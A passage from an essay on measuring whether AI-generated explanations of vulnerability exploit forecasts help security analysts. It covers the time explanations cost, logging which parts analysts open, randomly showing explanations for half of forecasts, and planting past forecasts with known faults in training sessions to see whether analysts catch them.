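Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much time it takes. If it adds three minutes to each of 30 forecasts a day, that adds up to an hour and a half. This may be worthwhile for a vulnerability manager who avoids one unnecessary interruption of a payment system, but not for a first-line analyst whose usual mistake wastes two hours once a week. The organisers should record time spent reading the explanation separately from time spent checking evidence. Singh and Mulgund found that explanations move analysts' attention from the original signal to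 the explanation itself, and this shift would not be visible in a single total.

### Recording use in daily work

A company should continue to measure whether explanations help after the trial ends, because analysts may behave differently at work. In a trial, they know that some forecasts are faulty, and nobody will ask them to defend their decisions to an auditor. At work, they may stop reading explanations after a week, or override a forecast because a different decision would be easier to justify, as Singh and Mulgund describe.

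The log can record the forecast, the model version, which parts of the explanation the analyst opened, what she decided and how long she took. Sandia's method is a good example to follow because it used existing records where possible and replaced usernames with codes. The log should also note which explanations were visible without a click, because a low opening rate could mean either that the explanation is useless or that its first line told the analyst what she needed.

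The amount of an explanation that analysts keep in the final report can also be a misleading measure of whether it helped. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, reports from which analysts had deleted the recommended action still had a median similarity of 94.2% to the assistant's drafts. The researchers also point out that analysts who had read the assistant's reasoning could not independently judge its accuracy. To measure accuracy, a company would have to give a sample of cases to other analysts who had not seen the assistant's output.

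Analysts probably open explanations for the harder cases, so comparing forecasts with opened and unopened explanations is also unreliable. A better test initially shows the explanation for a random half of forecasts and only the probability for the rest, with an option to request more in an emergency. The two halves will then be similar in difficulty, so the company can fairly compare analysts' decisions and the time they take.

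Outcome data will accumulate slowly, because attackers exploit few new CVEs and a successful defence may leave no record. Within weeks, the company can use daily logs to check whether analysts read the explanations and whether they act differently because of them. To learn whether those actions are better, the company can include a few past forecasts with known faults in a training session every few months and count how many the analysts catch.
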